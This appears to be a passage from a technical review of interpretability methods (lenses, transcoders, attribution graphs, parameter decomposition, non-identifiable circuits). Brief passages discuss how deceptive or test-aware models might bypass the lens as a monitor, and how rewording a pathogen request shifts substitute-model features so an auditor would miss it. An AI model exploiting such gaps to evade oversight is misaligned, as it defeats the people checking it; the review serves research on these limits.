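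The result does not quite support Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion that the word's causal role is limited to reporting the language and reasoning flexibly about it. The swap left the passage unchanged, and the passage's Spanish words may be enough to keep the model writing in Spanish. If the J-space and the passage are redundant routes to the continuation, changing only one could have no effect. To rule this out, a researcher would have to disable the other route and test the J-space again.

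A second experiment shows that a model can use information that doesn't appear in the readout. Sonnet 4.5 read eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. When it continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how many characters a line contained, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. More appeared when it was asked for the first letter of that number. The researchers then replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. The count changed from "46" to "65" and the first letter from "F" to "S", but the line breaks did not move.

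The line breaks didn't move, which is unsurprising because the readout contained almost nothing to swap. The more informative finding is that the model tracked the line's width in a form the lens did not detect. A word's absence from the readout is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the information the word describes.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each position, over a range of layers, they found the ten most active lens directions and removed the activation's component along each. They left out the directions for the words the model was most likely to say next, so as not to block the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage. On translation,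 summarising and writing sonnets, it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

The tasks that suppression harmed most mostly require more steps or longer answers, and almost any damage might harm those first. Mathematical word problems allow a somewhat better comparison, because suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer the same problems directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps did the job that the J-space otherwise does. But writing out the working also makes each step easier, so part of the difference may still be that direct answers are easier to disrupt.

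### Limits, commentary and replications

The basic lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "photosynthesis" may show up only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this by averaging a model's activations just before a chosen word in passages written to lead up to it. This let them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, changing the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, this version tends to skip ahead to the answer.

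A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might be parts of one thought or three separate associations. The researchers can't make sense of some lists. In roughly the first third of the layers the readout is mostly noise, and they don't know whether those layers lack content the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it. They also can't predict which new tasks will depend on the J-space, or explain how a concept enters it. They consider the lens useful but not sufficient for monitoring models that may be deceptive or aware of being tested, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space.

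*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, summarises a commentary by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who work on global workspace theory. They regard the results as strong evidence that some information in the model is available for many uses, and as preliminary evidence that the model monitors its own processing. They also stress differences from the brain. The J-space is a set of directions in shared units rather than a dedicated population of neurons, and the model has no body or lasting memory of events. Their commentary is mainly about the comparison with human consciousness, which is a separate question from whether a particular word in the readout influenced a particular answer.

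The article also repeats the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using a lens that the Neuronpedia project had built from 616 texts. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This example and the experiments by Yan and colleagues on Qwen3-8B support the claim that the readout works on models from other developers. Neither tests whether swapping the concepts changes those models' answers.

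### An exact reconstruction with the gates held fixed

The Jacobian lens uses one matrix for all prompts, which makes it less accurate on individual ones. In 2025, Golden took nearly the opposite approach with the "detached Jacobian", which is recalculated for every input and reproduces the model's output almost exactly.

The method relies on the structure of many current language models. Most of their nonlinear steps multiply a linear function of the signal by something that works like a gate. In attention, the gates are the attention weights. In an MLP, they determine how much of each neuron's signal passes through, and in normalisation the gate is the factor that rescales the stream. Golden runs the model on an input and holds all the gates at the values they took. If the model adds no constants along the way, what remains is linear, so the output is a sum with one matrix for each input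 token:

output = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₙxₙ

Here each x is a token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the start of the network.

Suppose a network computes y = g × x, where the gate g equals x. When x = 3, the gate is 3 and the output is 9. If the gate is held fixed, the derivative of y with respect to x is 3, and 3 × 3 = 9 reproduces the output. The ordinary gradient is 6, because changing x also changes the gate, and 6 × 3 = 18 is twice the output.

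The ordinary gradient better predicts the effect of changing x. When x goes from 3 to 4, the true output goes from 9 to 16. The gradient predicts 9 + 6 = 15, whereas the fixed gate predicts 3 × 4 = 12. The fixed-gate reconstruction is exact on the original input because it uses the gate's value there, but it doesn't show why the gate had that value or how the gate would respond to a different input.

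Exactness by itself is easy to achieve. In this example, the fixed rate of 3 is the output divided by the input, which anyone could calculate without looking inside the network. With vectors, infinitely many matrices turn a given nonzero input into a given output. Golden's matrices are more informative than an arbitrary choice because they come from the model's own weights and gates, so they describe how the signal travelled once the gates were set.

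For some behaviours, how the gates are set is most of what needs explaining. In indirect object identification, for example, earlier heads steer the name movers' attention away from "John". If the attention weights are held fixed, the matrices can show that information about Mary reached the output, and the sum can match every logit, but both leave out the steering that selected the name.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a related change to their lens, blocking the gradient through the attention weights. In their words, this separates "what gets moved" from "what gets attended to". The readouts remained similar, and the resulting directions sometimes had larger causal effects. This suggests that the lens depends mainly on the content that attention carries, and much less on how the model computes where to attend.

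To explain that decision, a researcher can treat the gate as the output. For the name movers, the researcher would measure how earlier components change the attention score for "Mary" relative to the score for "John", then patch those components to check the result. Mueller's second search of the numbered-list circuit worked the same way.

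## Substitute models that give the same outputs by another route

Golden's fixed gates rebuild a model's output from the model's own weights. Many researchers instead train a separate, more readable network to imitate part of the model, and then trace how this substitute works. With this approach, even a perfect account of the substitute may be wrong about the original model.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

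A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes circuits built from neurons hard to interpret. A transcoder is a wider layer trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few units active at a time:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec × φ(W_enc × x + b)

The encoder W_enc and the thresholds b determine what each unit, or feature, responds to. The activation function φ leaves most features at 0, and the decoder W_dec determines what the active ones add to the output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored the method in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, whose features typically combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity to account for.

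Olah considers the change from sparse autoencoders to transcoders more radical than it first seemed. A sparse autoencoder only redescribes a layer's activations, so a poor one may be unhelpful, but it doesn't describe how the layer computes them. A transcoder performs the layer's computation, and it may do so differently from the original.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

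*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a closer substitute for studying a particular prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run and adds an error correction at each layer. Suppose an MLP writes 5 along some direction and the active features supply 3 and 1.5. An error term of 0.5 makes up the difference. With these corrections, the substitute matches every activation on that prompt exactly, but such corrections could make any set of features match.

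An attribution graph shows how influence flows through this substitute. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The weight of an edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the rate at which the later feature's input responds to it. That rate comes from a Jacobian calculated with every nonlinear step held fixed, much as in Golden's method. The weights of the edges into a feature therefore add up to its input, apart from constant terms. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

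The graphs have two obvious gaps. They use the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the letter back to option B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Error terms also have no incoming edges, so the trace stops wherever it reaches one. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal.

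### Checking the graph against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' contributions in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one set of features computing the last digit and others estimating the size of the answer. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway, left the size estimate mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is good evidence that the pathways are separate. Reversing the features for 9 instead gave 91. This counts against the explanation that the model answered 98 because it was adding 9 to 9, since by the same reasoning it should now add 6 to 6 and answer 92.

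*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a substitute to a model organism, an animal such as a mouse that biologists study to learn about another species. It objects that a substitute counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, which tests only behaviour. This is a fair criticism of output scores, but less fair to the experiments on 36 + 59, in which researchers predict what will happen inside the original and then check.

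Broader tests gave mixed results. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the responses one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers. The case studies are also a lenient test, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect.

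### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder reproduces a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. The original layer calculates the absolute value of each input with two units:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each training input contains many numbers, most of them 0 and the rest random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data easily learns the same two units per number. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. When p made up only 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and outputs p.

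The sparsity penalty favours memorising p because the memorised solution needs only one active feature on p, whereas the correct solution needs three, one for each 1. Memorisation increased with both the frequency of p and the strength of the penalty. The original layer treats p like any other input, so the new feature describes the transcoder's training data and not the layer.

The outputs on p don't reveal the difference, but the Jacobians do. Suppose the memorising feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it writes its value to the first three outputs. On p it equals 1, so both versions output (1, 1, 1). These are their Jacobians for the first three numbers, with a row for each output and a column for each input:

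| | Original: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Memorised: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each output depends only on its own input in the original, but on all three inputs in the memorised version. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1) and the memorised version gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training penalty:

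penalty = ‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a real layer would take too long, but multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the results gives a quick estimate that is right on average. In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

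A transcoder can reduce this penalty artificially by using units that change its Jacobian but barely change its output. For example, if the decoder multiplies the output of a unit ReLU(100x − 99.9) by 0.01, then at x = 1 the unit adds only 0.001 to the transcoder's output but 1 to its Jacobian. The unit's activation is just 0.1, so it adds little to a sparsity penalty based on the size of activations. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active units makes such units less useful.

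Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable either. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons that also help represent others. If one concept uses ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong direction for that concept and nine weak ones that come from the other concepts. A transcoder that copied all ten directions would reproduce the nine weak ones it was meant to remove.

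### Why the Jacobian is informative here

Sensitivity identifies the mechanism much better in Olah's case than in the many earlier examples where it failed. In a single ReLU layer, the Jacobian at an input is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. Different inputs activate different neurons, so comparing Jacobians over many inputs recovers most of what the weights contain, however the neurons are numbered or scaled. The correct Jacobian for each input can also be computed from the original layer. The Jacobian lens, by contrast, spans many layers and averages away the differences between inputs.

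Even in one layer, two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights would cancel and not affect any Jacobian. The problem is much worse with several layers, because two networks that compute the same function in different steps have the same input-output Jacobian at every input.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in real language models. For a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.3. Nearly all of the agreement came from transcoder features that closely copied a single neuron in the MLP. Those features alone scored about 0.3, and the rest about 0.05. The rest also tended to change when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

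Some of the mismatch may be the clutter that Olah thinks a transcoder should ignore, and this comparison used only Jacobians. In a case study of addition, ablating the contributions of the neuron-like features cut the model's accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, which supports those features. But transcoders also found things that individual neurons did not. For 75.6 per cent of a set of two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on a model built so that the vectors its MLP neurons write are known. The average cosine similarity to those vectors was 52.6 per cent higher for the transcoder's vectors than for a sparse autoencoder's. Transcoders can therefore recover real structure, but finding a readable feature is not enough to show that they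 have done so.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

Ordinary transcoders imitate one layer at a time, so they have less freedom than cross-layer transcoders to depart from the original model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits the reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the longer graph showed.

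*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how such a shortcut can remove a necessary step. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to decide whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer makes the two comparisons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

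The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

Under enough sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and directly produced the comparisons and the final answer. Four more handled the inputs for which the answer is no. The transcoder had replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. An ordinary transcoder trained on the same network kept the second step.

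The training penalty favours the shortcut because it increases little when an active feature writes to extra layers. The penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one of those vectors have lengths that add up to 4.

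A feature for one of the yes inputs could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. Four units of this kind, one for each yes input, give the same final answer as the original network for all input values between −1 and 1. The two networks therefore have the same input-to-output Jacobians, so matching these would not reveal the shortcut. Examining the second layer alone would reveal it, because lowering the active comparisons lowers i in the original when the answer is yes, while nothing in the substitute's second layer uses the comparisons.

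When the researchers first shared the work, one reader said they cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. The four-unit shortcut supports their reply, since it goes wrong only on more extreme inputs. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = 0.5 and d = 0, for example, the original gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.5. The difference also has practical consequences on ordinary inputs, because blocking the signal between the layers would destroy the original's answer, while the substitute predicts no change.

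Although a single layer can do the whole task, this network uses two, so the missing step matters if the question is how this particular network does the task.

The evidence from language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders, also trained jointly across all layers, showed no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. This is what the shortcut theory predicts, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses the later layers more.

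The researchers also compared the two kinds of graph on the MIT software licence, where Gemma continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the ordinary transcoder graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs appeared to work together with features for selling. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling" in the MIT licence and similarly favoured words such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented licence.

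These tests are good evidence that the verb features correspond to something the model uses. One reader objected that the example might show only that this transcoder missed one feature, and the researchers said they were working on more cases. They also acknowledge that they don't know the true mechanism, so they can't rule out that the cross-layer graph is right about the licence.

The most direct remedy they propose is to penalise a feature's output to each layer separately, so that one feature with four output vectors is penalised as much as four features. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to other layers, the less it resembled individual neurons. They take this as a preliminary sign of unfaithfulness, but it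 is weak evidence, because a feature that correctly summarises work shared between several layers would not resemble a single neuron either.

### Substitute networks under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a substitute model's features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. In their example, the features active on a request about growing a culture indicate a pathogen. When a synonym replaces one of the words, the active features indicate workplace culture instead, so an auditor relying on them would let the request through.

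They measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. If 10 of the 20 stay the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. They tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of models. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap across layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. When another language model rewrote the whole sentence, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54.

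A change in features may reflect a change in the underlying model rather than a flaw in the substitute. Ladner and Althoff point out that the underlying model's next-token prediction changed after 21 per cent of the single-word replacements. A faithful substitute should change when the model does, but one that always displayed the same harmless features would score a perfect 1.

They therefore also measured the largest gap between the substitute's output and the correct one over a region of activations around a sentence and its variants. An adversarial search finds activations with a large gap, which gives a lower bound on the maximum, and a formal verifier proves an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so weakness in the verifier does not fully explain the increase.

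Training a sparse autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer to keep this gap small reduced the proven limit on the gap by about 90 per cent. Yet the verifier could guarantee survival under a paraphrase for only two or three of the top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff reasonably attribute much of this shortfall to the model's own fragility, since the retrained substitute follows the model more closely.

Their guarantee covers many inputs at once, which improves on comparing outputs one prompt at a time, but it limits only the difference in outputs. Two functions can stay within 0.01 of each other and still have very different slopes. As the four-unit shortcut shows, even exact agreement over a region doesn't establish that two functions compute their outputs by the same steps.

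### Splitting the model's own weights

Because parameter decomposition splits the original weights, every explanation it gives refers to something in the model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced an adversarial version, VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction in response. Training has four aims:

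- **Faithfulness to the parameters:** the subcomponents, plus a small remainder, add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few as possible are needed on any one input.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the output stays the same whichever of the unneeded ones are removed.
- **Simplicity:** each does as little as possible.

The third aim is much stricter than requiring the same output when all the unneeded subcomponents are removed together. If one subcomponent adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, both would seem unneeded in a test that only removed them together. VPD also covers removing either one alone, which would change the output by 3, so both count as needed. VPD's test therefore detects parts that cancel out, though it can still miss redundant ones, as Vigouroux and Sharkey found.

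It also guards against the kind of memorisation in Olah's example. Someone could make a separate set of weights for every training input and treat all the other sets as unneeded on that input. The output would be perfect with only the right set switched on, but switching on some of the others as well would make it wrong. Consistent with this, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many, whereas transcoders kept using extra features.

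Thousands of subcomponents have too many subsets to test them all, so during training a second network predicts how much each subcomponent matters on the current input. The method then removes a random amount of each subcomponent that doesn't seem to matter, and also searches for the removals that change the output most.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token position. The table gives the model's prediction loss (lower is better) and the share of its original training compute at which it had reached the same loss:

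| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the needed subcomponents preserves much of the model's behaviour but loses most of what the later part of training added. Adding back random amounts of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents also improves predictions, so as a group they must contribute something.

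The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the predictions had diverged from the original model's by 0.83 (KL divergence). After 320 steps it was 40.2, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents changes the predictions greatly. Bushnaq and colleagues think their method should do better, but they don't want complete robustness. An adversary can add up many tiny, accidental effects in parts the model barely uses, and a description that included all of those effects would be too long to be useful. They have no settled answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging it by the ablations and edits that researchers actually intend to make.

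When VPD and transcoders were each trained on their usual objectives, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives, though VPD still did better on tests it wasn't trained for. VPD's attribution graphs rely on gradients, so they can underestimate influence through saturated attention. Although the parts belong to the original model, the graphs show how strongly one part influences another but not the function that connects them.

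Bushnaq and colleagues tested their understanding by editing the output of a subcomponent that handles emoticons so that the model would complete them with "o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had picked the task because few subcomponents seemed to be involved, so the edit confirms what one of them does but gives little evidence about the other 10,000.

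## Different circuits for the same behaviour, and what experiments can settle

An explanation built from the model's own parts cannot mistakenly describe a substitute for the model. However, several circuits in one network can reproduce the same behaviour, and all of them may pass the usual tests. Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

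### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

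They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing a cutoff that turns the neuron's activation into 0 or 1. The choice of cutoff can change the gate. For example, if a neuron adds the two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR with a cutoff between 0 and 1, and AND with a cutoff between 1 and 2. An interpretation passed if applying each gate to its translated inputs always gave the same result as running the neuron and translating its activation. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

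Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that implement it. They tested each match with activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. After each patch, the network's output had to match what the algorithm would give after the same swap. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly, fitting the network in a total of 159 different ways.

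As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number but did not remove the ambiguity. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the number of substantially different explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases that could tell explanations apart. But the two algorithms are different accounts of how the network works, and both passed the strictest test in the study.

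### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and think it settles the dispute over whether distributed alignment search (DAS) produces illusions, once each side states what its explanations are for. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions.

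The comparison with physics favours circuits too much, because two circuits that agree on normal inputs usually predict different results for some intervention. In the capped network, where a and b can each produce the full output, a circuit with only a wrongly predicts that deleting a would change the output, and a circuit with only b wrongly predicts the same for b. Anyone who plans to edit the network therefore has a practical reason to prefer the explanation that includes both.

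Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify by experiment whatever it leaves out. Neither one-part circuit in this example would meet them. Preferring the simpler circuit would not rule out either one, because the two are equally simple. Sparsity did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments either.

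When many explanations fit a network, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation if the researcher allowed too many, and running more targeted interventions if the network contains several sufficient pathways. The paper accepts that no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes. But once researchers have fixed the questions they want answered, the permitted forms of explanation and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanation does best and whether several tie.

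### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task to test whether the problem persists in real language models. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

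At first, the models seemed to process rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words had more connections. In all five, circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for words in different bands. This difference in overlap was small but statistically reliable. In the largest model, the share of connections in common was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

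A transfer test counts against this conclusion. The researchers started with a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added those that appeared in only one band. If the added connections were specialised for rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, so 97 per cent of the benefit transferred, compared with 81 per cent in the smallest model. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

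The result depended on scoring circuits at the level of individual connections, or edges. Suppose head A sends its output to B and C, and the search selects only the connection to B. Edge-level scoring replaces the signal from A to C. Source-level scoring, which most circuit studies use, leaves all of A's outgoing signals intact because A belongs to the circuit. In the largest model, source-level scoring raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. The core then looked almost complete, so the added connections could hardly have improved it on any band.

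A control experiment showed that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall from the table relied on MLPs. In these models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

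Interchange interventions provided weaker support. When the researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the final position with the stream from a prompt in another band, the four larger models nearly always gave the other prompt's answer. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, regardless of how the model computed it.

Repeated searches on the same band also returned different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's prompts. Removing the connections of any one circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the model does not contain complete, separate copies of the mechanism. The circuits share connections the model needs and differ in others that can apparently replace one another. In every model above 70 million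 parameters, keeping only the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits.

On a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, 94 to 99 per cent of the benefit transferred, although the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. Both studies treated each head as a unit and combined all token positions, so they could have missed specialisation inside a head or at particular positions. Within those limits, finding two different circuits is poor evidence that the mechanisms differ unless each circuit also fails on the other's inputs.

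Non-identifiability causes practical problems if a company submits a circuit to a regulator. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices an analyst must make when evaluating a circuit and examines how they affect the resulting regulatory statement. It concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to switching between defensible choices.

### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

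When a search finds unstable circuits, it is sensible to repeat it and keep the connections that recur. This does not help researchers who start with an algorithm and search for it in the network if that search would succeed whatever the network did.

DAS looks for a direction in the activations, so it assumes that the network represents concepts linearly. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, does not. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if some translation between their states makes interventions on one match interventions on the other. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any invertible function, however complicated, then almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

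Their proof has two main assumptions besides the network's success at the task. Different inputs must leave different activations in every layer, and every layer must have some activations that would lead to each possible output. (The set of inputs must also be countable, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.)

Suppose a researcher wants to find one of the algorithm's variables in layer 5. The activations there identify the input, so the translation can recover the input and calculate the variable's value from it. When the researcher changes that value, the translation can map the new value to activations that make the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm requires. The translation is then performing the algorithm's computation itself, so the match is no evidence that the network performs it.

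Sutter and colleagues found such translations in practice. They trained the translations on Pythia models for indirect object identification, using an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With an eight-layer non-linear translation, swapping this variable produced the predicted answer every time in untrained models with random weights. The translations also worked on models too small to learn the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model.

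The theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists. Sutter and colleagues call the construction "extreme overfitting" and acknowledge that it may be impossible to learn from limited data or may fail on new inputs. The experiments are harder to dismiss because the researchers scored the translations on prompts not used in training, though from the same dataset. In a smaller network, one algorithm scored only about 50 per cent even with a non-linear translation, a result the researchers attribute to the translation's limited capacity.

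They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear translations, they will miss information that a network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any translation, they will find whatever they look for. There is no agreement on how complicated a translation to allow between these extremes, but researchers can still compare how complicated it has to be. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, translations with only one or two non-linear layers eventually became good enough, whereas the untrained model had needed more. Researchers who also measure this on an untrained network can therefore learn something about training that they cannot learn from the score alone.

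### Untrained networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such comparisons standard practice. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

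The proposed test runs the same method on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies scores as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048.

The researchers applied this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. In BERT, an earlier language model, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of the random copies. Even a random network turns "terrible" and "wonderful" into different activations, and a probe can learn to separate them. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

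With 20 copies, a trained layer must outscore all of them to reach the usual 5 per cent significance level, so the test may miss real effects. The trained model's advantage on film reviews did grow in the later layers. The negative result therefore gives more support to the view that comparison with chance is too easy a test than to the view that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

Researchers can also keep the trained word embeddings and randomise only the layers above them, to test whether a result depends on anything beyond the embeddings. In the final layers of Pythia-160M, probe results for the latitude and longitude of places did depend on more than the embeddings.

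The paper describes beating a random network as a low bar, and rival explanations of a trained network may all clear it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) therefore asks researchers who make a causal claim to list the assumptions under which their evidence would establish it, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

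### How many trials a claim needs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when experiments can establish a claim about mechanism and how many trials this takes. They study certificates, which are rules for deciding when results are strong enough to assert a claim. If the claim is false, an experimenter following the rule has a probability of at most α of asserting it.

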